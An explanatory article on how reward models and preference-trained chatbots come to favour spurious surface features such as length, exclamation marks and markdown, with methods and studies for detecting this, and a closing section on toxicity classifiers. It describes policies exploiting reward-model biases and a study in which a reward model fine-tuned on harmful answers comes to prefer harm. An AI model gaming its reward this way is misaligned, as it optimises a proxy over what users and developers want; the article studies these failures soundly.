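# Detecting spurious features in reward-trained language models

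## Reward training and what makes a feature spurious

In reward training, a spurious feature is a property of text that correlates with high reward even though the reward's designers did not want to reward it. Length is the most studied example. Developers train chatbots on human preferences to get better answers, but longer answers tend to be preferred, and the finished chatbot writes at length. Bold type, bulleted lists, exclamation marks and stock phrases are also suspected of being spurious. All of these are surface features, which a person or a simple program can detect without judging the text's quality.

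Spurious features are hard to find after training because a reward is a single number, which doesn't show which qualities of a response earned it. A response full of exclamation marks may score highly because of the marks or because the answer is friendly and complete.

### From preference pairs to a policy

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its standard form. Developers start with a language model already fine-tuned on good example responses. The model writes two responses to a prompt x, and an annotator (in some datasets, another AI model) picks the better one. Repeating this produces a dataset of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

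The developers then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y). Since the annotators gave choices and no numbers, the training needs a rule that connects the two. The common rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset.

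That loss does not measure quality, so if the chosen responses contain more exclamation marks than the rejected ones, a reward model can lower its loss by giving exclamation marks a higher score, whatever the annotators' reasons were. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data equally well, and that a spurious feature can therefore be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity.

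Next comes the policy, the language model that the developers train to earn high scores. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model from which it started, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved away from the reference. The constant β sets the price of moving. Developers charge this price because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. The same objective works with any scorer, that is, anything that gives a text a number: a toxicity classifier can take the reward model's place.

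The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two responses are identical except for one feature, which adds δ points to the score. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the response with the feature, relative to the other, by exp(δ/β). With β at 0.05, a feature worth a tenth of a point makes a response about 7.4 times as likely relative to the alternative as it was before. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the formula shows how a small preference in the scorer can make a feature conspicuously common in the policy's responses. It also implies that a response with almost no probability under the reference model stays rare even if the scorer would rate it highly.

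Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate scorer. They solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x), and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

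−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

Developers can minimise this directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model and without sampling new responses during training. The quantity β log(π/π₀) then acts as an implicit reward. An investigator who has both models can compute it for any response, but there is no separate reward model to examine before the policy exists. DPO policies can still learn spurious features, and wordy policies have been found after both RLHF and DPO.

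### Competing definitions

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to chance or to a third variable that drives the other two. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on this causal sense. The others called a correlation spurious because it failed to hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), did harm (80), or was one that a human would not use (53); some papers gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user intended.

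Work on reward training varies in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) defines both target and spurious features as features of the prompt. The target feature determines which of two reward functions applies, while the spurious feature only tends to be present when the target is. In one task, the prompt opens with a rating out of ten. If the rating is above six, which is the target feature, the policy earns reward for positive text; otherwise, it earns reward for negative text. The spurious feature is the word "review" in front of the rating. It is clear which feature is spurious because the researchers wrote the reward function and the word "review" is not in it.

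That certainty disappears when the reward comes from human preferences. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) divide features into targets, the values that developers intend a model to learn, and "spoiler" features, which the reward model picks up by accident. They labelled the dialogues in Anthropic's preference dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness for 19 features. They treated helpfulness and harmlessness as the targets and the other 17 features as spoilers, including eloquence, positive sentiment, honesty and coherence. Yet few developers would regret it if a reward model learned to reward honesty. The classification depends on which features someone chose as targets, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to identify spoilers.

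*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a judge instead of a declared list to decide which rewarded attributes are biases. For an attribute A, it compares responses that have A with near-identical responses that lack it. R(A) is the average difference in reward (with A minus without), and J(A) is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the version with A, counting ties as half. A is a bias of the reward model if it raises the reward on average (R(A) > 0) but the judge picks it less than half the time (J(A) < 0.5). The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong language model used in place of human readers.

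A program can apply this definition, but its weakness is that the judge may share the reward model's biases. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), summarising earlier work on length, notes that GPT-4 as a judge shares reward models' preference for verbosity. An attribute that both favour never meets the condition J(A) < 0.5, even if human readers strongly dislike it.

More formal definitions refer to a true reward, the score that a response deserves. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are known. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) defines spurious factors as those that do not causally influence the true reward. These definitions are exact, but nobody knows the true reward for an open-ended conversation, so applying them still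 requires someone to judge what is wanted from a response.

### When a longer answer is only longer

Papers disagree about whether response length is a spurious feature. Someone who asks how to replace a bicycle chain needs all the steps, while someone who asks for the boiling point of water gains nothing from three paragraphs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* names length as an example of a spurious factor. Lamparth and colleagues would generally count it as relevant, because a longer answer can be more comprehensive, but they add that length also carries the effects of hedging, flattery and padding. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines causal attributes as those that depend on the question and the answer together, and spurious ones as those that depend on the answer alone. By that criterion, an answer's word count is spurious,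 but whether it is long enough for the question is not.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes features in text classification by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that altering the feature would change the label in a text that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in a text that has neither. Punctuation in a film review scores low on both, and an ideal model would ignore it. The word "not" cannot settle the meaning of a sentence alone, but a reader who ignores it will misread many sentences. The paper calls both kinds of feature spurious because neither is sufficient, so a spurious feature in this sense may be one that even a perfect model has to use.

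Exclamation marks look like the punctuation case. Length is closer to "not", because cutting an explanation to five words usually ruins it, but adding three hundred words does not correct a wrong one. If that is right, a scorer that ignores length is the wrong goal, and the fault to look for is extra reward for words that add nothing.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built a test on roughly this principle. They used school arithmetic problems, whose answers a program can check, and prepared three responses to each: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). They state that length should not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed. A reward model that meets this standard picks the correct response over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct response is concise or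 verbose.

All five reward models in the study erred, but in different directions. The oldest rewarded verbosity, while several newer ones penalised it so heavily that short wrong answers could score higher than long correct ones. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses. A pupil might reasonably prefer a 171-word solution to a 477-word one, and a small length penalty would match that preference. A penalty large enough to outweigh correctness is clearly a failure in arithmetic, because everyone agrees that correctness comes first. There is no similarly agreed priority for judging advice on a difficult conversation with one's manager.

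A length reward can produce more than padding. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on a reward that depended only on length. On a question-answering dataset, simulated annotators preferred its responses to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for a policy trained on a learned reward model. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the longest of eight responses from the starting model, the win rate was only 48%, although these responses were longer than the length-trained policy's (141 tokens, or word pieces, against 118). The length-trained policy had therefore improved in some way besides length. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference model discouraged repetition, so the policy reached the required length by writing more descriptively.

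### Prompt features and output features

The definition from Cruz and colleagues applies to text that the policy reads, whereas length, bold type and exclamation marks in a response are features of text that it writes. "The policy uses the feature" means something different in each case, so a test for one does not work for the other.

A behaviour depends on a prompt feature if changing the feature changes the behaviour. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tests for this dependence in agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a web search. It compares how often the agent calls the tool when the same question is asked with and without a cue. If the task does not need the tool, more calls with the cue than without it indicate that the cue is causing the extra calls. An unnecessary call need not lower the reward, since the agent can ignore the search result and still answer correctly.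 Rewarding the final answer may therefore leave the habit in place.

No such comparison exists for an output feature, because the feature is not in the policy's input and so cannot be deleted from it. An investigator can establish that the policy displays the feature more often than some baseline, such as the reference model, but this difference in frequency does not show whether the feature ever increased the policy's reward.

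A reward model reads both the prompt and the response, so features of the response are inputs to the reward model but outputs of the policy. Saying that a reward model uses exclamation marks means that its score depends on them, which one can test by editing the response, whereas saying the same of a policy means only that it tends to write them. The effect of a response feature on the score can also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues found a reward model that favoured lists when the user asked for a how-to guide but showed no such preference across a broad mixture of prompts.

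### Five claims about one habit

Suppose a company has trained a chatbot on preference pairs, and users complain that it uses exclamation marks everywhere. The company suspects that the reward is the cause. This case and all its figures are invented, but researchers do measure this feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts exclamation marks, along with characters, paragraph breaks and bold markers, as possible sources of bias in reward models. Actual reward models differ in how they treat exclamation marks, and Wang and colleagues mention one from earlier work that gave them lower scores.

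The company's suspicion contains five separate claims. The company has already decided that the marks are unwanted, and the claims don't establish this, because all five could equally be true of a feature it wants.

One claim is that the feature correlates with the preference labels. The company takes every pair in which exactly one response contains an exclamation mark and finds that annotators chose that response 60% of the time. This result describes only the data, but it shows a pattern that a reward model could have learned. The annotators may have been choosing friendliness without noticing the punctuation.

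Another is that the feature correlates with the score. The reward model scores 5,000 new responses, and those with exclamation marks average 0.8 points more than those without. This is the naive difference, the mean score with the feature minus the mean score without it. A reward model whose scores did not depend on punctuation could produce the same difference if it rewarded warmth and warm responses tended to contain exclamation marks. The difference also depends on which responses are scored. Lamparth and colleagues make this point about any measured reliance on a feature, since its value on the texts chosen for an audit generally differs from its value on the texts that a policy writes after training.

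To show that changing the feature alone changes the score, the company has to intervene by replacing every exclamation mark with a full stop, leaving the words as they are, and scoring both versions. Each original and its edited copy form a counterfactual pair, and the mean change in score across the pairs estimates the average treatment effect. If the originals score 0.1 points higher on average, then 0.7 points of the 0.8-point naive difference came from other properties of the responses in which the marks appear. The naive difference can also understate the effect. If the marks occurred mostly in poor responses, it could be zero even though the marks themselves raised the score. Punctuation is unusually easy to test because a program can swap it without changing the words. Length is harder because doubling an answer's length also changes other properties of the answer.

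All this concerns the scorer, which is a different model from the policy. Showing that the policy's behaviour displays the feature, or depends on it, requires the policy's own responses. The company samples 1,000 responses from the chatbot and 1,000 from the reference model to the same prompts, and counts 2.1 exclamation marks per response for the chatbot and 0.3 for the reference model, so the chatbot displays the feature. To test whether the chatbot also responds to exclamation marks in the user's message, which are a prompt feature, the company changes the user's punctuation and counts again.

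Knowing the scorer's bias would not have been enough to predict either result. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn a bias of its reward model, because the text that triggers the bias may be very unlike anything the reference model writes. One bias they found was a higher reward for triple spaces between words, which appeared in none of the ordinary responses they checked.

The remaining claim is that the reward for exclamation marks caused the chatbot to use more of them. The rise from 0.3 to 2.1 marks per response happened between the reference model and the finished chatbot, but the same training also rewarded warmth, which may increase the use of exclamation marks. A later round of fine-tuning on cheerful example dialogues could also have caused the rise. To test the claim, the company trains a second chatbot from the same reference model, with the same prompts and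 settings, except that the reward model now scores a copy of each response in which full stops replace the exclamation marks. If the new chatbot writes 0.4 marks per response, the reward for the marks caused most of the habit. If it writes 2.0, something else did, most likely the reward for warmth. In that case, reward training could still have caused the habit, but not through the reward model's response to punctuation.

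Because two training runs differ by chance, such a comparison needs several runs of each kind. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model with a length penalty at three strengths, including zero, and ran each setting four times. Accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 without the penalty to 0.41 at the highest strength. Accuracy without the penalty stayed at the starting model's level, so the researchers could attribute the loss to the penalty rather than to reinforcement learning in general. The penalty shortened responses from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. A company that stops rewarding exclamation marks would therefore have to check what its chatbot does instead.

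## Correlating surface features with reward scores

Most searches for a spurious feature begin with correlations, because these need only some responses, their scores and a way to detect the feature. Analysts then use statistical adjustments to compare responses that are alike in other respects and try to isolate the feature's own effect on the score. They can adjust only for properties that have been recorded.

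### The basic analysis

The analyst samples responses from the reference model and the trained policy on the same set of prompts, so the policy cannot appear to favour lists merely because it received more requests for them. Several responses per prompt are better than one because later steps compare responses to the same prompt. The scorer, usually the reward model from training, then rates every response. The analysis is the same if the scorer is a toxicity classifier.

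Next, the analyst records the features of each response. A short program can count words, exclamation marks, bold markers and list items. Detecting politeness or hedging requires a labelling model, usually a strong language model that answers a yes-or-no question about each response. These labels are also useful for properties that nobody suspects of being spurious, since a surface feature may be associated with high scores because it occurs alongside one of them.

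The analyst first compares how often the policy displays each feature before and after training. For a yes-or-no feature, the analyst then computes the naive difference in score between responses with and without it. For a count, such as the number of words, the analyst usually computes Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the values of each variable and correlates the ranks. It runs from −1 to 1, and a single extremely long response cannot dominate it.

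These figures pool responses to different prompts, whose scores are not comparable. Since only score gaps within a prompt matter in training, a reward model may add any constant to every score for a given prompt, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. Requests for recipes could receive both longer answers and higher scores than requests for dates, even if length earned nothing. A regression avoids this problem by giving each prompt its own constant:

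score(i, j) = α(i) + β₁·f₁(i, j) + … + β_K·f_K(i, j) + error

Here i is the prompt, j is one of its responses, and f₁ to f_K are the recorded features. The constant α(i), called a fixed effect, accounts for whatever all responses to prompt i have in common. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much higher a response scores than another response to the same prompt when it has one more unit of f₁ and the other features are equal.

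That comparison is hard to make when two features nearly always occur together, as bold type and bulleted lists may. The regression then has few responses with only one of them, and the coefficients can vary widely from sample to sample. A common check for this collinearity is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. If they predict 80% of it, the factor is 5, and the coefficient's standard error is about 2.2 times what it would be if the feature were unrelated to the others. Revel and colleagues removed features with a factor above 5. The drawback is that the coefficient of the remaining feature then includes the effect of the removed one.

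An analyst who tests forty features unrelated to reward at the usual 5% level should expect about two false positives. The Bonferroni correction guards against them by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. In one of Revel and colleagues' regressions, insults had a coefficient of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.05. The p-value was about 0.014 before correction, which would count as significant, but 0.24 after it.

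Finally, the analyst repeats the regression on prompts not used to choose the features. Chance effects tend to disappear, but effects due to confounding usually remain. In confounding, the feature accompanies something else that the scorer rewards, and the two will occur together on the new prompts too.

### A feature that the scorer ignores

An invented example shows how these checks can miss confounding. A scorer gives polite responses 2 points and all others 0, regardless of exclamation marks. Of 100 responses with exclamation marks, 80 are polite, so their mean score is 1.6. Of 100 responses without them, 30 are polite, so their mean score is 0.6. The naive difference is 1.0 point, although the true effect of exclamation marks is zero.

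The correlation between marks and score is 0.50, and the difference is about eight times its standard error, so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for thousands of features. Collecting more responses would only make the estimate more precise.

Splitting the responses by politeness removes the difference in score between those with exclamation marks and those without. Among the polite responses, the 80 with marks and the 30 without all score 2. Among the others, the 20 with marks and the 70 without all score 0. A regression on both features controls for politeness in one step, giving politeness a coefficient of 2 and exclamation marks a coefficient of 0.

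If nobody recorded politeness, the analyst cannot split the responses by it, and the regression gives exclamation marks a coefficient of 1.0. In general, when one property is missing from the analysis,

naive difference = true effect + (effect of the missing property) × (difference in how often it occurs)

which here is 0 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.0. A scorer that gave 1 point for exclamation marks and nothing for politeness would produce the same naive difference. Counterfactual pairs could tell these scorers apart without any measure of politeness.

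Adjusting for more properties does not always improve the comparison, however. Suppose a labelling model judges whether each response sounds enthusiastic and treats exclamation marks as a sign of enthusiasm. Comparing only responses with the same label then removes part of the marks' effect on the score, so a scorer that rewards exclamation marks could appear not to. The analyst should adjust for properties that accompany the feature but not for those that result from it, and the data alone are not enough to tell which are which.

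### Feature imprint

Revel and colleagues applied the regression to all 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's preference dataset. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each of the 321,600 dialogues for the 19 features. The published regression covers 15 of them, leaving out two lists (the topics discussed and the groups discriminated against) and two labels that describe the assistant's part of the whole conversation. The equation is

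r(tᵢ) = αᵢ + Σ β_τ · tᵢ(τ) + εᵢ

where tᵢ is either of the two dialogues in pair i, r(tᵢ) is its reward and tᵢ(τ) records whether it has feature τ. Revel and colleagues call β_τ the feature imprint. With only two dialogues per prompt, the fixed effect αᵢ has a simple consequence: a pair provides information about a feature only if one dialogue has it and the other lacks it.

They fitted the equation to two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both were trained on datasets of web search answers, summaries and instruction following, but only the later one was also trained on Anthropic's preference pairs. Because both scored the same dialogues with the same labels, any difference between their coefficients must come from the reward models.

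| Feature of the last response | Earlier reward model | Later reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Breaches someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |

The harmlessness coefficient rose by almost three points, on a scale where the later model's scores run from −8.5 to 6.2. The dataset was meant to teach a preference for harmlessness, and the changes for privacy and refusals are consistent with that preference. Eloquence, which Revel and colleagues had classed as a spoiler feature, lost some of its influence, but its coefficient remained clearly positive.

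With the later model, eloquent responses scored 0.81 points higher than other responses to the same prompt with the same 14 other labels. This doesn't establish that the model rewards eloquence for its own sake, because length is not among those labels. The same OpenAssistant model rewarded verbosity in the arithmetic test by Fein and colleagues, so if GPT-4 Turbo is more likely to call a long response eloquent, some of the 0.81 is due to length.

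The negative coefficient for coherence is also easy to misread. It does not mean that the reward model prefers contradictions. Coherent responses are usually helpful too, so once the regression holds helpfulness fixed, the coefficient depends on unusual cases, such as a response that contradicts itself but that the labelling model still judged helpful.

Revel and colleagues also counted how often each reward model agreed with the human choices. The earlier model scored the chosen response higher in 57% of pairs and the later one in 74%. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model agreed with the human choice and the later one did not, even though the later model had trained on these pairs.

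That 26% is not a count of errors caused by spurious features, because some of the disagreement may come from careless or debatable human choices. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither response in 73% of the pairs, and Revel and colleagues found many of the pairs indistinguishable when they read them. Where the labels did favour one response, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs on which both reward models had agreed with the human, but in only 34% of those on which both had disagreed. The gap could also arise if GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models share a notion of helpfulness that differs from the annotators'.

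To test whether wording alone could change the result, they had a smaller language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing only vocabulary and grammar and keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the three style labels tested (coherence, eloquence and sentiment), only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that a rewrite turned agreement into disagreement rose by about a tenth when it made the chosen response less positive or the rejected response more positive. Eloquence had no detectable effect, despite its large coefficient in the main regression. The rewriting test was much smaller, so it neither supports nor refutes that coefficient.

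The labels are the weakest part of the study, as Revel and colleagues acknowledge. They relabeled 1% of the dataset with two open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The new labels agreed well with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness and coherence and somewhat less on helpfulness, but for sentiment and eloquence they were in some cases entirely uncorrelated. The harmlessness result is therefore fairly secure, but the fall in eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81 shows only that the reward fell for text GPT-4 Turbo labeled eloquent.

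### The length correlation in 2023 and 2026

A program can measure length unambiguously by counting words, and researchers have measured it for longer than any other surface feature. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and correlated length with reward within each set of eight. The average correlation was 0.72 for a reward model trained on answers to general questions, 0.55 for one trained on technical answers and 0.67 for one trained on synthetic conversations.

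The preference data were much less skewed towards length than these figures suggest. Always picking the longer response would have matched the preference label in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs respectively. Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by examining the reward models during training, and found that the models scored the two responses in most pairs about equally. Where the scores differed clearly, the longer response had usually won the pair, and when the models scored the wrong response much higher, it was usually the longer one. The models may therefore have learned a much stronger preference for length from a few easy examples than the dataset as a whole contained.

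One attempt to remove the correlation between response length and reward score balanced the data so that the longer response won as often as it lost at each size of length gap. For general questions, this lowered the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. For synthetic conversations, the correlation stayed at 0.62 despite the balancing.

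To see how much length contributed to the policy's improvement, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band. Splitting the 200 responses by politeness works the same way. On general questions, training raised the average reward by 0.82, but the average rise within a band was only 0.02, or 2% of the total. The within-band rise was 27% of the total for synthetic conversations and 53% for technical answers.

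The 2% figure is based on few comparisons, because average length had risen from 100 to 230 tokens and few length bands held many responses from both models. When a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain in reward occurred within bands. In both cases, most of the gain came with longer responses. This analysis cannot determine whether the reward model gave higher scores for the extra words or for the extra information in them.

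More recent correlations are much smaller. In 2026, Lamparth and colleagues measured five reward models on responses to general instructions and school arithmetic problems. For general instructions, the within-prompt correlation was 0.17 for the old OpenAssistant model and 0.13, 0.09, 0.07 and −0.06 for four newer ones. For arithmetic, it was 0.30 for the old model and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer ones. Better training data probably explain part of the decline since 2023, as the developers of the newer models had tried to remove the preference for length. They cannot explain all of it, because the OpenAssistant model is also from 2023 and its correlation on general instructions is far below 0.72 too. The two studies also used different prompts and responses.

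The same measurements show why the fixed effect for each prompt matters. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled all responses to the general instructions, the correlation averaged 0.316 in absolute size across the five models, against 0.103 within prompts. They then applied a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. The pooled correlation fell to 0.037, but the average within-prompt correlation rose slightly, to 0.116. After the correction, all four newer models favoured shorter responses, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt preference would affect a policy trained on the corrected rewards.

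### Balancing surface features in advance

Researchers who create their own preference pairs can prevent some confounding instead of adjusting for it afterwards. If a feature is equally common in the chosen and rejected responses, learning it does little to help a reward model tell them apart. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) gives a recent example in its study of emergent misalignment, where narrow training on harmful material makes a model favour harm in unrelated areas.

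Puri and Prakash fine-tuned a reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, labelling the harmful answer as the chosen one. They tested it on 799 pairs covering eight areas, from law to sport. The model scored the harmful answer higher in none of these pairs before the fine-tuning and in 88% afterwards. One possible explanation is that the harmful answers were longer or sounded more certain, and the model learned only to reward those features.

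They anticipated the objection when they built the data. One language model wrote the harmful and the sound answers in separate passes, so that it would not write them as a contrasting pair, and its instructions set the length and the amount of hedging independently of which answer was harmful. A different language model wrote the test pairs. Puri and Prakash then published a table of the result, which includes these averages per response:

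| Dataset | Tokens, chosen | Tokens, rejected | Hedge words, chosen | Hedge words, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training pairs | 221 | 235 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Financial training pairs | 202 | 223 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Politeness control | 139 | 107 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| Test pairs | 174 | 179 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The chosen answer is the harmful one in every row except the politeness control, where both answers are sound and the chosen one is more polite. In the medical and financial training pairs, the harmful answers are slightly shorter than the sound ones and hedge about as much. A reward model could have learned from these pairs to prefer shorter answers, but the harmful answers in the test pairs are only five tokens shorter on average. That gap is probably too small to explain a swing from 0% to 88%.

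The control was meant to show the effect of fine-tuning without harmful answers, but its chosen and rejected answers are not balanced in their surface features. The chosen answers are 29% longer than the rejected ones and contain 37% more hedge words. Exclamation marks appear in 41% of the chosen answers and in none of the rejected ones. The reward model fine-tuned on the control scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, although none of its training examples were harmful.

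Puri and Prakash report the imbalance and suggest that it may account for this result, since the harmful answers in the test pairs also contain more hedge words. They measured the rank correlation between the reward model's preference and the difference in hedging between the two answers. It was 0.07 before the fine-tuning and 0.26 after it, so the model had apparently learned some preference for hedging from the control. This correlation does not establish that hedging caused the result, and they mention another possible explanation, which is that the polite answers tend to be less specific and the harmful answers more reassuring. The balance table does not measure reassurance. Such a table can rule out only the features it includes, but readers can see what those features are and propose others.

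### Style-controlled rankings

Public rankings of chatbots use the same regression, with human votes in place of reward scores. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry model, with one rating θ per chatbot. The style-controlled version adds the differences in style between the two answers:

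P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁·d₁ + … + γ_K·d_K)

Here d₁ might be the difference in length, and γ₁ the weight of length in the votes. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a rating gap of 0.41. If A's answers are usually longer, and the regression attributes 0.30 of that gap to length, a gap of 0.11 remains. A should then win about 53% of votes between answers of equal length.

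LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this control because GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. Controlling for length and markdown (the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type) changed the order. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the rankings, implements the control as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model.

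Other rankings have adopted the idea. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a regression adjustment to votes by an automated judge. The adjustment brings the results closer to Chatbot Arena's human votes and makes it harder for developers to raise a model's standing by making it wordier. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, unrelated to Revel and colleagues' SEAL, describes a ranking from September 2025 that controls for length, markdown and loading time. A user's impatience with slow loading could affect the vote, and an analysis of the text alone would miss this.

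In these regressions, the chatbots' ratings act as the fixed effects. The same two chatbots are compared many times, and which one gives the longer answer varies. If the longer answer tends to do better across these comparisons, length receives a positive weight. But a chatbot may write more when it has more to say, and then the weight on length includes some of the value of the content. Controlling for length would unfairly lower the rating of a chatbot whose answers are long for good reason. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which adds sentiment to the controls, acknowledges the same problem, since its analysis is observational and a positive tone may go together with better answers. Unlike the unadjusted ranking, which records which answers people preferred, the adjusted ranking estimates what they would prefer if style were equal, so it depends on the regression having separated style from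 substance.

### Rare features, noisy labels and the choice of responses

A regression can estimate a feature's effect only if the feature varies across the responses. A feature that occurs in 0.5% of responses will appear about once in a sample of 200. Even in Revel and colleagues' 321,600 dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo found sexually explicit material in only 0.3% of the chosen responses and 0.7% of the rejected ones. The standard error of the coefficient for sexually explicit material was about six times that for eloquence. A regression on ordinary responses would also have missed the preference for triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found, because those responses contained no triple spaces.

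An error in the label for one feature distorts the coefficient of another. Suppose that in the example of the 200 responses the analyst does record politeness, but with a labelling model that mislabels 20% of the responses in every group. Of the 68 responses with exclamation marks that are labelled polite, 64 are polite, and their mean score is 1.88. Of the 38 without marks that are labelled polite, only 24 are, and their mean score is 1.26. That leaves a difference of 0.62 among responses labelled polite, and the difference among those labelled impolite is 0.81. The regression combines the two into a coefficient of about 0.71 for exclamation marks, whose true effect is still zero. Adjusting for labels that are 80% accurate has therefore removed less than a third of the false effect. Checking the labels against a second labelling model, as Revel and colleagues did, at least shows which adjustments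 deserve little trust.

Coefficients also depend on which responses the analyst samples. Lamparth and colleagues measured a within-prompt length correlation for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B of 0.13 on general instructions and 0.02 on arithmetic. Before fine-tuning the same model, Puri and Prakash measured a rank correlation with length of 0.34 on preference pairs. The three figures were not computed in quite the same way, but they could differ even if they had been, because a scorer might reward extra words in a short answer and penalise them in a long one. The length coefficient would then be positive in a sample of short answers and negative in a sample of long ones. Lamparth and colleagues constructed a reward function with a curved response to one feature and showed that the feature's coefficient could be 1.00 or −1.40, depending only on the feature's average level in the sample.

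Reward training changes the average relationship between a surface feature and the reward score, so it helps to run the regression separately on responses from before and after training. If the coefficient for length is positive before training and near zero afterwards, the model may have lengthened its answers until adding more words no longer raised the reward. If the trained model puts an exclamation mark in every response, the analyst can't estimate that feature's coefficient from the later sample and has to use the responses from before training, where the feature still varies.

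## What toxicity scores respond to besides toxicity

A toxicity classifier rates how rude or hateful a text is. Developers use these ratings as rewards to train language models to be less offensive, a process called detoxification. The suspected spurious features are words that name a group of people, the grammar and spelling of a dialect, and swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. A model can earn a high reward by learning to avoid these features, for example by no longer mentioning gay people.

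### From labelled comments to a reward

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect online comments, ask annotators which ones are toxic, and train a network to predict the labels. The network then scores any new text between 0 and 1, and the negative of that score is used as the reward. Training then works as it does with a reward model, except that the policy usually continues an unfinished text instead of answering a request.

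The prompts usually come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings from the web that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. Its toxicity scores come from the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training data. For the reward, researchers often use a classifier they can run on their own machines.

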